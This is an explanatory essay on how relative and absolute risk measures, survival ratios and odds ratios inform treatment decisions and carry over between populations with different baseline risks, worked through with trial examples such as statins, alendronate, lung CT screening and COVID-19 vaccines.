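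In the Heart Protection Study, which tested the cholesterol drug simvastatin in more than 20,000 people with heart disease or at high risk of it, the relative reduction in deaths is not enough to decide whether a patient should take the drug, because the choice also depends on the patient's baseline risk and values. Sprenger and Stegenga report that 14.7% of the placebo group and 12.9% of the simvastatin group died within five years. That is a relative reduction of 12.2% and a risk difference of 1.8 points, so 56 people had to take the drug for five years to prevent one death. Suppose a patient would take the drug if at most 100 people had to take it to prevent one death. The break-even baseline is 1 / (100 × 0.122), or 8.2%, so a patient with this threshold and a baseline risk like that of the trial's participants should take the drug. A healthier patient with the same threshold and a 5%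 chance of dying in five years should not, if the relative reduction is the same for that patient, because about 163 such people would have to take it to prevent one death. A patient who dislikes tablets less and would accept a threshold of 300 has a break-even baseline of 2.7%, and so should take the drug even with a 5% risk.

For an option that brings some benefit but raises a risk, the break-even baseline is the highest baseline at which the option is worth taking. The drug in the StatPearls example multiplies the yearly risk of a seizure by 2.8. A patient who would accept up to 1 extra seizure per 200 people for the drug's benefits has a $k$ of 0.005 and a break-even baseline of 0.005 / 1.8, or 0.28%. An ordinary patient's risk of 0.057% is well below that. By the same standard, a patient with a baseline of 5% should refuse the drug if it multiplies their risk by the same amount.

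Side effects are often risks too, so weighing them against a treatment's benefit can require their baseline rates as well. *Measuring Effectiveness* (Stegenga, 2015) gives a version of the model in which every harmful effect has its own risk difference, weighted by how bad the effect is. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack and doubles the risk of a serious bleed, and a patient thinks the two are equally bad. If the baselines are 4% for a heart attack and 0.5% for a bleed, the drug prevents 2 heart attacks per 100 people and causes half a bleed, so the patient should take it. If the baselines are the other way round, the drug prevents a quarter of a heart attack per 100 people and causes 4 bleeds, so the patient should not take it. The relative risks are the same in both cases, so the patient cannot make the choice from them alone.

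### Treatments from separate trials

Sprenger and Stegenga's result applies to a treatment and the alternative tested against it in the same trial. But patients often have to choose between two drugs that no trial has compared directly. One trial compared drug A with a control treatment, another compared drug B with its own control, and the patient needs the difference in the chance of recovery between A and B. Jäntgen points out that neither trial's risk difference is that number, and works out what a patient can do with each of three levels of knowledge about the baselines.

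A patient who doesn't know the baselines cannot rely on either kind of measure. Suppose drug A raised recovery from 20% to 30% in its trial, and drug B raised it from 60% to 65% in another. A would look better to a patient who knew only that the increases were 10 and 5 points, but the chance of recovery is 30% with A and 65% with B. Jäntgen concludes that the measures provide no information about the difference between the drugs when the baselines are unknown, which is slightly too strong. If A raised recovery by 60 points and B lowered it by 50, at least 60% of patients would recover with A and at most 50% with B, whatever the baselines were. Few real pairs of trials differ by this much.

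A patient who knows both baselines can use either the absolute increase or the relative risk. If the baseline is 20%, adding 10 percentage points gives 30%, and so does multiplying by a relative risk of 1.5.

The measures come apart when the patient knows that the two baselines are equal but does not know what they are. The baseline then cancels out of the subtraction:

$$p_A - p_B = RD_A - RD_B$$

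With relative risks it does not cancel:

$$p_A - p_B = p_0 \times (RR_A - RR_B)$$

In Jäntgen's example, the relative risk of recovery is 1.25 for A and 1.02 for B, and A's extra cost is 0.15 of the value of recovery. At a shared baseline of 70%, the chance of recovery is 16.1 percentage points higher with A than with B, so the patient should choose A. At 50%, the difference is 11.5 points, so the patient should choose B. The break-even baseline is 0.15 / (1.25 − 1.02), or about 65%.

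| What the patient knows about the two baselines | Two risk differences | Two relative risks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not enough | Not enough |
| They are equal, but their size is unknown | Enough | Not enough, unless the costs are equal |
| The size of each | Enough | Enough |

Jäntgen concludes from the middle row that if researchers gave the same control treatment in every trial of drugs for a disease, readers would have good grounds to treat the baselines as equal and could compare the drugs by their risk differences. The trials would also need similar patients, because recovery rates on the same placebo differ greatly between 50-year-olds and 80-year-olds. Jäntgen also notes that these conditions are unnecessary if researchers publish the absolute risks, since readers can then subtract one from the other however the trials were set up.

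All three cases assume that the frequencies in a trial are the patient's own chances, which Jäntgen calls a substantial simplification. The baselines of 20% and 60% in the earlier example might differ only because A's trial enrolled sicker people. Comparing 30% with 65% would then mislead a patient choosing between the drugs, because the patient starts from the same state of health with either drug.

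### Two options that reduce different risks

The equal-cost rule also fails when the two options act on different outcomes, because each outcome has its own baseline. Ubel (2018) compares drugs for two diseases. The first drug cuts the risk of one outcome by 50%, or half a percentage point, so the risk must fall from 1% to 0.5%. The second cuts hospital admissions from 30% to 27%, a relative reduction of 10% and an absolute reduction of 3 percentage points. For 1,000 patients with each disease, the first drug prevents 5 events and the second prevents 30.

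With equal costs and equally bad outcomes, the 50% drug is better only if

$$p_{50} \times 0.5 > p_{10} \times 0.1$$

which means that its baseline $p_{50}$ must be more than one-fifth of the other drug's baseline $p_{10}$. In Ubel's example it is one-thirtieth. A reader does not need either baseline to apply this test, only a rough idea of how common one disease is compared with the other. If the outcomes are not equally bad, each side also needs a weight for severity, and the 50% drug would win in Ubel's example if its outcome were more than six times as bad as a hospital admission. The baselines drop out altogether only in special cases, such as when the cost of each option is itself proportional to the risk it reduces.

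The same problem can arise with a single drug, depending on how the outcome is defined. Sprenger and Stegenga imagine a blood-pressure drug that reduces heart attacks but has no effect on migraine, in people for whom the two are unrelated. The drug's relative risk for "a heart attack and migraine" is the same as its relative risk for a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 4% to 2% and 10% of people have migraine, the risk of having both falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. The relative reduction is 50% for both outcomes, but the drug prevents 20 heart attacks per 1,000 people and only 2 cases of the combination. Sprenger and Stegenga warn that this lets a company choose how to present its results, since a narrower outcome can show the same percentage reduction while fewer people benefit.

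### The dispute over reporting only absolute measures

Stegenga recommended in 2015 that researchers always report effectiveness in absolute terms and "only sometimes" in relative terms as well. One of his reasons was the decision model, in which the risk difference is enough to make a choice and the relative risk is not. He also argued that doctors and patients overestimate treatments when they see only a relative figure.

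Stegenga's main illustration was alendronate, a drug for weak bones. In a four-year trial, 2% of women on placebo and 1% of women on the drug broke a hip. The drug's supporters advertised a 50% reduction, while Stegenga called the drug "barely effective" because the difference was only 1 percentage point. Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, reply that he picked a secondary result. The trial mainly studied spine fractures, in women who had already had one. The table uses the trial figures that Hoefer and Krauss quote, and Stegenga's figures for hip fractures.

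| Fracture | Placebo | Alendronate | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1 point |
| Spine, with symptoms | 5.0% | 2.3% | 54% | 2.7 points |
| Spine, found by measuring X-rays | 15.0% | 8.0% | 47% | 7 points |
| Any with symptoms | 18.2% | 13.6% | 25% | 4.6 points |

The three relative reductions are all near 50%, but the absolute reductions differ by a factor of seven. Hoefer and Krauss are right that the hip result alone gives a poor picture of the drug. But they correct it with absolute numbers, and the relative figures would not have revealed the difference. Even the 1-point reduction for hips does not make the drug "barely effective", because whether it is worth taking depends on how bad a broken hip is compared with four years of tablets. Stegenga replies in *Red herrings about relative measures* that the five-word remark was only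 an illustration, and that nobody can infer effectiveness from the size of an effect alone.

Hoefer and Krauss also offer a case in which an absolute figure on its own misleads. A traveller is visiting a place with an outbreak of a rare disease that kills or disables for life. Her doctor mentions a vaccine that lowers the chance of infection by 1.2 percentage points, and she may well decline it. Without the vaccine, 1.5% of visitors catch the disease, and the vaccine lowers that to 0.3%, a relative reduction of 80%. They argue that also hearing the 80% figure would make her more likely to take this sensible precaution.

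Stegenga objects that the case works only because the vaccine has almost no drawbacks, so any measure shows that she should take it. If the vaccine has significant drawbacks, she needs to weigh them against the benefit of 1.2 points. He adds that giving a patient the 80% figure because it will change her mind is steering her, and that the same reasoning would permit deceiving her for her own good.

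Under the expected-utility model, Stegenga is right about the vaccine, since a 1.2-point reduction in the risk of a serious disease is enough to justify a cheap injection. The traveller's mistake is to call 1.2 points small without comparing it with anything, and the 80% would change her mind only by impressing her. The two risks can be worked out only from both figures together. Dividing 1.2 points by 80% gives the 1.5% baseline risk, and subtracting 1.2 points from that gives the 0.3% that remains. Reporting both measures is therefore a roundabout way of reporting the two risks, which the doctor could simply have told her.

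Hoefer and Krauss give a better example, a hypothetical HIV vaccine that is 95% effective. Far less than 1% of the general population catches HIV, so the absolute reduction in a broad trial would be tiny. A person with a much higher risk of exposure would learn little from that reduction but could learn a lot by applying the 95% to their own risk, if the percentage stays the same at a higher baseline. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* makes this the main objection to Sprenger and Stegenga's conclusion, since patients seldom have the same baseline as trial participants and a well-chosen ratio may apply to them better than a difference.

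Official advice is divided. According to Hoefer and Krauss, the *New England Journal of Medicine* asks authors to report absolute counts or rates first and relative measures after them. Stegenga cites the British pharmaceutical trade association's code of practice, which forbids companies to mention a relative risk without the absolute risk but lets them give the absolute risk alone. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Characteristics and reporting of number needed to treat* summarises a review of 875 trials in six major medical journals, of which only 28.5% reported at least one absolute risk reduction and 8.7% at least one number needed to treat.

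Jäntgen takes a middle position, arguing that relative measures are as good as absolute ones for a chooser who knows the baselines, but never provide anything that absolute measures and baselines would not. Sprenger and Stegenga had not acknowledged the first point. Jäntgen recommends reporting either absolute measures or the risks themselves. Stegenga, who saw the argument before publication, wrote that he would welcome such limits on his earlier conclusions.

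### Are equal risk differences worth the same?

The case for the risk difference rests on the assumption that a fall of 1 percentage point is worth the same whatever the starting risk. Two heart drugs might have the same price and side effects but be given to patients at very different risk. One lowers a patient's risk of dying of a heart attack over the next few years from 3% to 2%, and the other lowers it from 100% to 99%. Both drugs have a risk difference of 1 point and a number needed to treat of 100, but many people would turn down the first and eagerly take the second.

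The model treats the two drugs as equally worthwhile because 1 point times the value of survival is the same for both. We can keep the model and still explain the difference by looking at costs. The model assumes that a treatment costs everybody the same, but a patient who will otherwise certainly die has little other use for the money and little to fear from side effects that take years to appear. For that patient $k$ is smaller, so the same 1 point can justify the drug. The chance of survival may also bring something the model leaves out, such as hope in the meantime.

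Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain a preference between the two heart drugs. Thoma (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, gives the example of a minigolf player who can have one certain win or a 55% chance of two. The gamble has the higher average, 1.1 wins, but a player may take the certain win because they care less about a second win than about the first. Each heart patient either lives or dies, so there is no second benefit to care less about, and expected utility rises in a straight line with the chance of survival.

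To value the two gains differently, a person would have to weight the probabilities unequally. A cautious person might value a chance of survival by its square. Raising the other patient's chance from 97% to 98% is then worth 0.98² − 0.97², or 0.0195, while raising the desperate patient's from 0% to 1% is worth only 0.0001. A person who instead values a chance by its square root would value the desperate patient's gain about 20 times as much as the other patient's. It is disputed whether either weighting is rational, but both are incompatible with using the risk difference alone.

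The relative risk reduction is 33% for a drug that lowers a patient's risk from 3% to 2%, but only 1% for a drug that lowers it from 100% to 99%. A person who judged by these relative reductions would favour the first drug, though it is the one most people would rather refuse. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* recommends calculating the value of each option from its own absolute risk rather than from a difference or ratio. A patient who knows the absolute risk with and without the drug can then give each whatever weight seems right.

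## Whether a multiplier holds when the baseline changes

Patients who want to know their risk with a drug usually have to multiply a relative risk from a trial by a baseline risk from records of people like themselves. The answer is right only if the drug has the same relative risk in that group as in the trial. Researchers call an effect measure portable if it stays the same across groups with different baseline risks. Writers of worked examples often assume this. In *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit*, for example, de Moel-Mandel (2022) assumes that a treatment has a relative risk of 0.6 at baselines of 2%, 20% and 40%.

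If a treatment has any effect, its relative risk and risk difference cannot both stay the same between groups with different baseline risks. Anyone who applies a result from one group to another therefore has to choose which measure to hold constant. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018) describes a hypothetical trial in which a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%, and investigators want to predict the risk with the drug in a group whose baseline is 10%.

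| Measure carried over | Value in the trial | Predicted risk at a baseline of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.5 | 15% |
| Odds ratio | 1.515 | 14.4% |
| Risk difference | 1 point | 11% |
| Survival ratio | 0.99 | 10.9% |

The drug's estimated effect is 5 extra cases per 100 people using the relative risk and 0.9 using the survival ratio. All four measures fit the trial's overall result exactly, so that result gives no reason to prefer one of them.

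### Blood-pressure drugs and stroke

The relative risk sometimes holds when the baseline changes. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) uses published figures on strokes over five years among people with high blood pressure, some at moderate risk of stroke and some at mild risk.

| Group | Untreated | Treated | Relative risk | Risk difference | Number needed to treat | Odds ratio |
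|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 20% | 12% | 0.6 | −8 points | 13 | 0.55 |
| Mild risk | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.6 points | 167 | 0.60 |

A doctor who had results only for the moderate group could have multiplied 1.5% by 0.6 and correctly predicted the mild group's risk with treatment. Subtracting the moderate group's 8 points from 1.5% would have given an impossible risk of −6.5%. The drugs reduce stroke risk by the same proportion in both groups, but doctors must treat about 13 times as many patients in the mild group to prevent one stroke.

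For the two groups together, the number needed to treat is 22, which is far too high for the moderate group and far too low for the mild one. It would change in a clinic with a different mix of patients, but the relative risk would still be 0.6.

This is a single example, and it concerns a preventive treatment. Colnet and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the agreement may be looser than it appears from the rounded figures.

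### Russian roulette

The relative risk fails badly in a thought experiment that Huitfeldt published in 2019 and several statisticians have since reused. Researchers who don't know how a revolver works want to measure how Russian roulette affects mortality. They randomly assign people to play one round or none, and count deaths from any cause over the next 28 days. The revolver has six chambers and one bullet.

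Suppose 6,000 people play, and 1% of them would have died within the 28 days anyway. That is 60 people. The gun can make a difference only to the other 5,940, and it kills one in six of them, or 990. The total is 1,050 deaths, a risk of 17.5%. Now suppose another 6,000 people play whose baseline risk is 10%. Of these, 600 would have died anyway, and the gun kills one in six of the other 5,400, or 900. The total is 1,500 deaths, a risk of 25%. In symbols,

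$$p_1 = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - p_0)$$

and subtracting the baseline gives a risk difference of

$$RD = \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - p_0)$$

which gets smaller as the baseline rises, because fewer people are left for the gun to kill. The survival ratio is

$$SR = \frac{1 - p_0 - \tfrac{1}{6}(1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} = \frac{5}{6}$$

and the baseline has cancelled out.

| Baseline risk | Risk for players | Risk difference | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Survival ratio |
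|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.5% | 16.5 points | 17.5 | 21 | 0.833 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3 | 0.833 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 points | 1.17 | 1.4 | 0.833 |

Researchers who ran the trial in the 1% group and applied its relative risk to the 10% group would predict that 175% of the players die. They would predict 70% with the odds ratio and 26.5% with the risk difference. Only the survival ratio gives the correct figure of 25%, because 90% would have lived without the game and five-sixths of those, or 75% of all players, survive it.

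The revolver poses the same danger to every player in every row, so the relative risk falls from 17.5 to 1.17 entirely because the risk of dying from other causes rises. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* gives a more realistic example with the same structure, in which users of a strong new opioid cannot measure their doses, so each dose carries some chance of a fatal overdose. If that chance is the same for everybody, a study of healthy young users would find a very large relative risk and a study of very sick users a modest one.

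### Sheps's rule

In her 1958 paper, Sheps proposed a rule for choosing between the two ratios. Researchers should count survivors and use the survival ratio when an exposure causes harm, and count cases and use the ordinary relative risk when a treatment prevents harm. She chose this rule because she thought the denominator should consist of the "persons who could have been affected". A harmful exposure can affect only people who would otherwise have escaped harm, and a protective treatment can affect only people who would otherwise have become cases.

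If Russian roulette never saves anyone, everyone who survives the game would also have survived without it. The game can only remove people from the group who would have survived anyway, and the survival ratio is the fraction of that group who remain. That fraction depends on the gun, not on how many people were going to die of something else. Likewise, if a treatment never causes a stroke, everyone who has a stroke while taking it would also have had one without it. The relative risk is then the fraction of people heading for a stroke whom the treatment fails to protect. If blood-pressure drugs fail 60% of those people, the relative risk is 0.6 whether there are 200 of them per 1,000 or 15.

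Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) turned the rule into a formal causal model in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* They start from an invented example about penicillin and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In every population, 1% of people have a gene that makes them react to penicillin, and the gene is unrelated to their other allergies. Populations differ only in how often people react to something else during the two weeks of treatment.

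| Baseline risk | Risk with penicillin | Relative risk | Risk difference | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 10.99 | 0.999 points | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.99 | 0.99 points | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.09 | 0.9 points | 0.99 |

The relative risk ranges from an elevenfold increase to a 9% increase, even though the drug has the same effect on the same share of people everywhere. The survival ratio is constant because it equals the share of people without the gene.

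Huitfeldt and colleagues use the word "switch" for a gene that turns on a drug's effect. They describe four kinds and ask which are biologically believable. A gene that makes penicillin trigger anaphylaxis is easy to imagine, and it makes the survival ratio stable. For the relative risk of anaphylaxis to be stable instead, some people would need a gene that protects them from every allergic reaction as long as they avoid penicillin, which is far-fetched.

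For treatments that prevent an outcome, unlike those that cause one, the plausible mechanism keeps the relative risk stable when the baseline changes. Penicillin, for example, prevents rheumatic fever, a complication of some throat infections, in patients whose bacteria are sensitive to it. A stable survival ratio would require patients who are bound to develop rheumatic fever unless they take this particular drug, whatever their immune system does.

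Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest that evolution explains the asymmetry. Hardly any human ancestor took penicillin, so natural selection could not remove a gene that does harm only in people who take it. But a gene that prevented all allergies in people who don't take penicillin would have spread until everybody had it. The argument works only for exposures that were absent or universal in the evolutionary past, so it gives no reason to expect any measure of the effect of being male or female to be portable.

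Sheps's rule is easy to follow in practice when an outcome is rare. A doctor can multiply the patient's baseline by the relative risk for benefits and add the trial's risk difference for harms, because the survival ratio is then very close to 1 minus the risk difference. For example, if a drug raised the risk of a side effect from 2% to 4% in a trial and a patient's baseline is 3%, the relative risk gives a risk of 6% with the drug, while Sheps's rule gives about 5%.

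The gap between the two methods can be much larger. The seizure drug in the StatPearls example has a relative risk of 2.8 and adds about 0.1 points to an ordinary person's yearly risk. For a patient whose baseline is 5%, applying the relative risk gives 14%, or 9 extra points, while applying the survival ratio gives 5.1%, or 0.1 extra points. A patient willing to accept half a point of extra risk would refuse the drug based on the first figure and take it based on the second. To decide, the patient needs to know how the drug's harm combines with the existing risk, as well as the published multiplier and an accurate baseline.

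### Objections to the rule

Sheps's rule may also fail for the seizure drug, because people who already have seizures may be more sensitive to a drug that provokes them. If so, the survival ratio from ordinary patients would underestimate their risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept this. Their proof requires susceptibility to the drug to be independent of the baseline risk, and they note that this may not hold for allergic reactions, since some people are prone to them in general. Researchers can compare people with similar susceptibility, if they can measure it, or work out how far off the prediction might be. For most drugs and side effects, the true risk probably lies between the predictions from the two ratios.

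A relative risk changes with the baseline when a treatment prevents a condition in some people and causes it in others. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, does both. Huitfeldt and colleagues (2018) describe a hypothetical drug that prevents 95% of the cases that would have occurred but causes the condition in 1% of the people who would have escaped it. At a baseline of 0.5%, the drug raises the risk to 1.02%, a relative risk of about 2. At a baseline of 5%, it lowers the risk to 1.2%, a relative risk of 0.24. Doctors who applied the relative risk from a trial in low-risk people would withhold the drug from high-risk patients, whose risk it would cut by about three-quarters.

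The rule for benefits also does not cover deaths from all causes, because a drug that may be enough to stop a particular infection from killing a patient cannot prevent death from every other cause. Huitfeldt and colleagues exclude this outcome from their argument.

The rule also depends on which state counts as the starting point. Dust is a harm, so its survival ratio of 0.875 for the cough should hold at other baselines. Masks are a benefit in the dusty rooms, so their relative risk of 2/3 should hold too. In a factory where 40% of clean-room workers have the cough, the survival ratio gives a risk of 47.5% in the dusty rooms. Multiplying that by 2/3 gives 31.7% with masks, so masked workers would have the cough less often than workers in clean air. The contradiction disappears if clean air is the default and masks only undo the effect of dust, but we can't learn that from the risks alone.

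Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, object to relying on a single ratio. In their example, an exposure raises men's risk of a bad outcome from 70% to 90% and women's from 20% to 30%. The relative risk is 1.29 for men and 1.5 for women, so the exposure seems to hurt women more. But men's chance of avoiding the outcome falls from 30% to 10%, a third of what it was, while women's falls from 80% to 70%, seven-eighths of what it was, so the exposure seems to hurt men more. When Shannin and Brumback draw all four risks at random between 0 and 1, the two ratios conflict about which group is hurt more one time in six. Real risks aren't spread evenly like that, so the one in six is only a rough guide. They advise researchers to calculate both ratios, publish the risks, and discuss any disagreement. This is sensible advice for someone describing a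 study, but a doctor with a patient from a third group still has to choose one ratio to apply to that patient's baseline risk.

### Which measure varies least in practice

Researchers have compared the measures across large collections of trials to see which varies least. In the study they cite most often, Deeks found in 2002 that relative measures vary less from trial to trial than risk differences do. Senn reached a similar conclusion about the risk difference in 2011. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider Deeks's evidence for the relative risk convincing where treatments reduce risk, the half of Sheps's rule that the blood-pressure figures illustrate. For harms, they say researchers should make it a priority to test whether the survival ratio is stable.

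The evidence that ratios stay stable when the baseline changes is weaker than it looks. Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele pointed out in 2015 that the usual statistical tests detect variation in risk differences more easily than variation in ratios, so a ratio can look stable because the test missed its variation. Confirming that a ratio holds in a new group also requires measuring the effect there, which removes the need to carry the ratio over. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

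In 2022, Doi and colleagues urged medical researchers to replace the relative risk with the odds ratio, arguing that the relative risk depends on the baseline and the odds ratio does not. Xiao and colleagues replied that odds ratios also change with the baseline in published collections of trials, and that neither measure is always portable. The examples above support Xiao and colleagues. The odds ratio falls from 21 to 3 in Russian roulette, and in the blood-pressure data it moves from 0.55 to 0.60 while the relative risk stays the same. The odds ratio never predicts a risk above 100% or below zero, but the 70% it predicts for the roulette players is still wrong.

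The odds ratio has another defect that matters when the mix of people changes. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which an exposure raises the risk from 20% to 60% in women and from 0.6% to 3.5% in men. The odds ratio is 6 in both groups, but it is 3.9 for the whole population, in which 1 person in 11 is a woman. Two countries with different proportions of women can therefore have different odds ratios even if the odds ratio for women is the same in both countries and so is the odds ratio for men. Statisticians call such a measure non-collapsible, meaning that its value for a whole population is not a weighted average of its values for the subgroups. The relative risk, the survival ratio and the risk difference are all collapsible.

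### The case for carrying a risk difference

Colnet and colleagues prove that, among collapsible measures, only the risk difference can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. They argue that applying a risk difference to a new population therefore takes less information, which seems to contradict Sheps.

The method is to calculate the risk difference for each group of patients in the trial, then average these differences, weighted by each group's share of the new population. If 10% of a clinic's patients are in the moderate blood-pressure group and 90% are in the mild group, the average benefit is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 1.34 percentage points, so the clinic must treat about 75 people to prevent one stroke. The calculation needs no stroke data from the clinic, but it assumes that moderate patients there also benefit by 8 points and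 mild patients by 0.6.

To apply a trial's risk difference to a new population, researchers must adjust for every characteristic that changes the difference and is more common in one population than the other. They can ignore characteristics that raise the baseline without changing the difference. Colnet and colleagues simulated an outcome affected by six characteristics. Four differ between the trial and the new population, but only two of those four change the risk difference. Adjusting for those two is enough to recover the right risk difference, but other measures of the effect require adjusting for all four.

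The simulation uses an outcome measured on a continuous scale, where a treatment can add the same amount to everyone. Yes-or-no outcomes seldom work like that. Colnet and colleagues make an exception for Russian roulette, where anything that changes a player's baseline also changes the risk difference, so the risk difference loses its advantage. The same happens in their blood-pressure example, where treatment lowers the risk of stroke by 0.6 percentage points in mild patients and 8 in moderate patients because their baselines differ. To apply the risk difference in another country, a researcher would have to adjust for everything that affects the risk of stroke there. The theorem is correct, but its practical advantage depends on the treatment lowering risk by the same number of points whatever the starting risk, and such treatments are hard to find. For treatments that act in only one direction,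 Colnet and colleagues also arrive at Sheps's rule.

### One ratio and two baselines in lung screening

Researchers who agree on the ratio can still disagree about the benefit. In *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026) used results from the National Lung Screening Trial, which offered heavy smokers and former smokers in the United States three yearly scans, with low-dose CT for half and ordinary chest X-rays for the other half. Over six years, 6.3% of the CT group and 6.8% of the X-ray group died of any cause, a relative risk of 0.92.

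Robertson and colleagues estimated the effect of CT screening on everyone in the country who met the trial's entry rules. They used a 2005 national health survey, in which 951 people qualified, and tried two methods. The first predicted deaths from trial data alone, after adjusting for differences in age, smoking, illness and other characteristics between the trial's volunteers and the people in the survey. The second multiplied the trial's relative risk by the death rate recorded in the survey.

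| Method | Risk without CT screening | Risk with it | Relative risk | Benefit | Number needed to screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial volunteers only | 6.8% | 6.3% | 0.92 | 0.53 points | 189 |
| Trial data adjusted to the survey population | 8.7% | 8.0% | 0.92 | 0.62 points | 161 |
| Relative risk times the survey's own baseline | 15.0% | 13.7% | 0.92 | 1.23 points | 81 |

The relative risk is 0.92 in every row, but the benefit is twice as large with the survey's baseline as with the adjusted one. The survey's baseline is better because it is the observed death rate, 15%. Almost nobody in the survey could have had a CT scan for lung cancer in those years, so this rate directly shows the risk without screening. The adjusted trial data are more than 6 points too low. People who volunteer for trials tend to be healthier than their age and smoking history suggest, and adjusting for recorded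 characteristics doesn't remove the gap. The X-rays are unlikely to explain it, since another large trial found that chest X-ray screening did not reduce deaths.

The figure of 1.23 points is less secure than the 15%. The survey can show that a predicted baseline is wrong, but it cannot test the relative risk, because nobody in it had the scans. The outcome is also death from any cause, and Huitfeldt and colleagues say the rule for benefits does not apply to that outcome. CT screening can prevent deaths from lung cancer but not deaths from most other diseases. If the people in the survey died more often mainly because they had more heart disease, screening would save about as many of them as in the trial, and the benefit would be nearer to half a point. If they also had more lung cancer, 1.23 could be about right. Robertson and colleagues' confidence interval for the benefit, 0.04 to 2.41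 points, includes both values. Applying a relative risk for lung cancer deaths alone to the survey population's lung cancer death rate would give a more reliable estimate.

### Vaccine efficacy and the opposite error

Applying a risk difference instead of a ratio to a new baseline causes errors that are especially clear with vaccines, because the baseline risk of an infection can rise or fall tenfold within months. Vaccine efficacy is a relative risk reduction. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, 162 of 18,325 people in the placebo group (0.88%) and 8 of 18,198 vaccinated people (0.04%) fell ill, giving an efficacy of 95% and a risk difference of 0.84 percentage points.

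During the pandemic, some researchers criticised the vaccine's 95% relative risk reduction as misleading and wanted the absolute reduction of 0.84 percentage points put forward instead. *Causal Analysis of Absolute and Relative Risk Reductions*, by Meder, Wu and Rebitschek, responds by applying each number to 1,000 health workers with a baseline risk of 10%. Without a vaccine, 100 of them would fall ill. A 95% reduction leaves 5 cases, while subtracting 0.84 points leaves about 92, which would make the vaccine seem nearly useless.

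| Baseline risk | Predicted risk using 95% efficacy | Predicted risk using 0.84 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.025% | −0.34% |
| 0.88% (the trial) | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9.16% |
| 100% | 5% | 99.16% |

The two predictions agree only at the trial's baseline. The trial's risk difference understates the vaccine's benefit in a larger epidemic and overstates it in a smaller one. Below a baseline of 0.84%, it predicts a negative number of cases. The 100% baseline represents an experiment in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

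Comparing vaccines by their risk differences goes wrong for the same reason. De Moel-Mandel reports that the AstraZeneca vaccine had an efficacy of 67% and a risk difference of 1.3 percentage points, larger than Pfizer's 0.84. But infection was more common where the AstraZeneca trial took place. The baseline risk in that trial was about 1.9% (1.3 / 0.67), and at that baseline a vaccine with 95% efficacy would have prevented about 1.8 cases per 100 people.

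Meder and colleagues conclude that relative reductions predict effects at a new baseline better than absolute ones do. For vaccines this fits Sheps's rule, since a vaccine prevents cases, but it doesn't justify multiplying relative risks for side effects. Efficacy can also change. A new variant of the virus can lower it, and a vaccine that stops 95% of infections from ordinary contact may stop a smaller share when researchers drip the virus into a volunteer's nose. The 5% in the last row of the table is a prediction that only an experiment could check.

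### A borrowed risk difference or a local baseline

All this bears on the argument that patients should decide by risk differences because the relative risk alone cannot settle a choice. That argument takes for granted that the trial's risk difference is also the patient's. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* works out how wrong a borrowed figure can be before it leads to a bad decision. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the trial's risk difference exceeds the patient's true one, and let $k$ again be the smallest benefit that justifies the treatment. A treatment that looks worthwhile in the trial is really worthwhile for the patient only if

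$$\varepsilon < RD_{\text{trial}} - k$$

Suppose a doctor tells a patient in the mild blood-pressure group that the drugs cut the risk of stroke by 8 percentage points, which is the figure for the moderate group. The true benefit for this patient is 0.6 points. A patient who wants a benefit of at least half a point would still be right to take the drugs, but one who wants at least 2 points would end up taking drugs they should refuse.

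Nobody can calculate the error from applying a trial's risk difference to a patient without already knowing the patient's true risk difference, but comparing their baselines gives its direction. If a treatment prevents something, patients with a lower baseline than the trial's participants will usually gain less than the trial's risk difference, and patients with a higher one will gain more. If an exposure is harmful, the added risk is usually larger for people with a lower baseline and smaller for those with a higher one, as in Russian roulette.

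In the paper, Parkkinen therefore recommends using what is known about how the treatment works to choose the ratio least sensitive to the baseline, then applying it to a baseline measured among people like the patient. A risk difference borrowed from another group has to be adjusted for every cause of the outcome that is more common in one group than in the other, whereas a well-chosen ratio has to be adjusted only for whatever makes people more or less susceptible to the treatment. The local baseline can come from counting cases among untreated people. Parkkinen calls the approach contentious and does not claim that it is always better. If nobody knows how a treatment works, there may be no good reason to trust one ratio over the other.

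Parkkinen also wants studies to publish the risks in both groups, which matters even more under Sheps's rule. A patient who reads that a drug raises the risk of a side effect by 50% needs the trial's baseline to convert that figure into a survival ratio, and then their own baseline to predict their risk. Shannin and Brumback cite a review of 222 medical papers in which 68% left the groups' risks out of the abstract, 35% reported them nowhere, and 13% gave too little information for readers to calculate them.

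## Turning a percentage claim into an absolute risk

When a report gives only a relative risk as a percentage, readers who want the absolute risk have to find a baseline rate elsewhere and multiply. The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from using the wrong group's baseline or misreading what the percentage compares.

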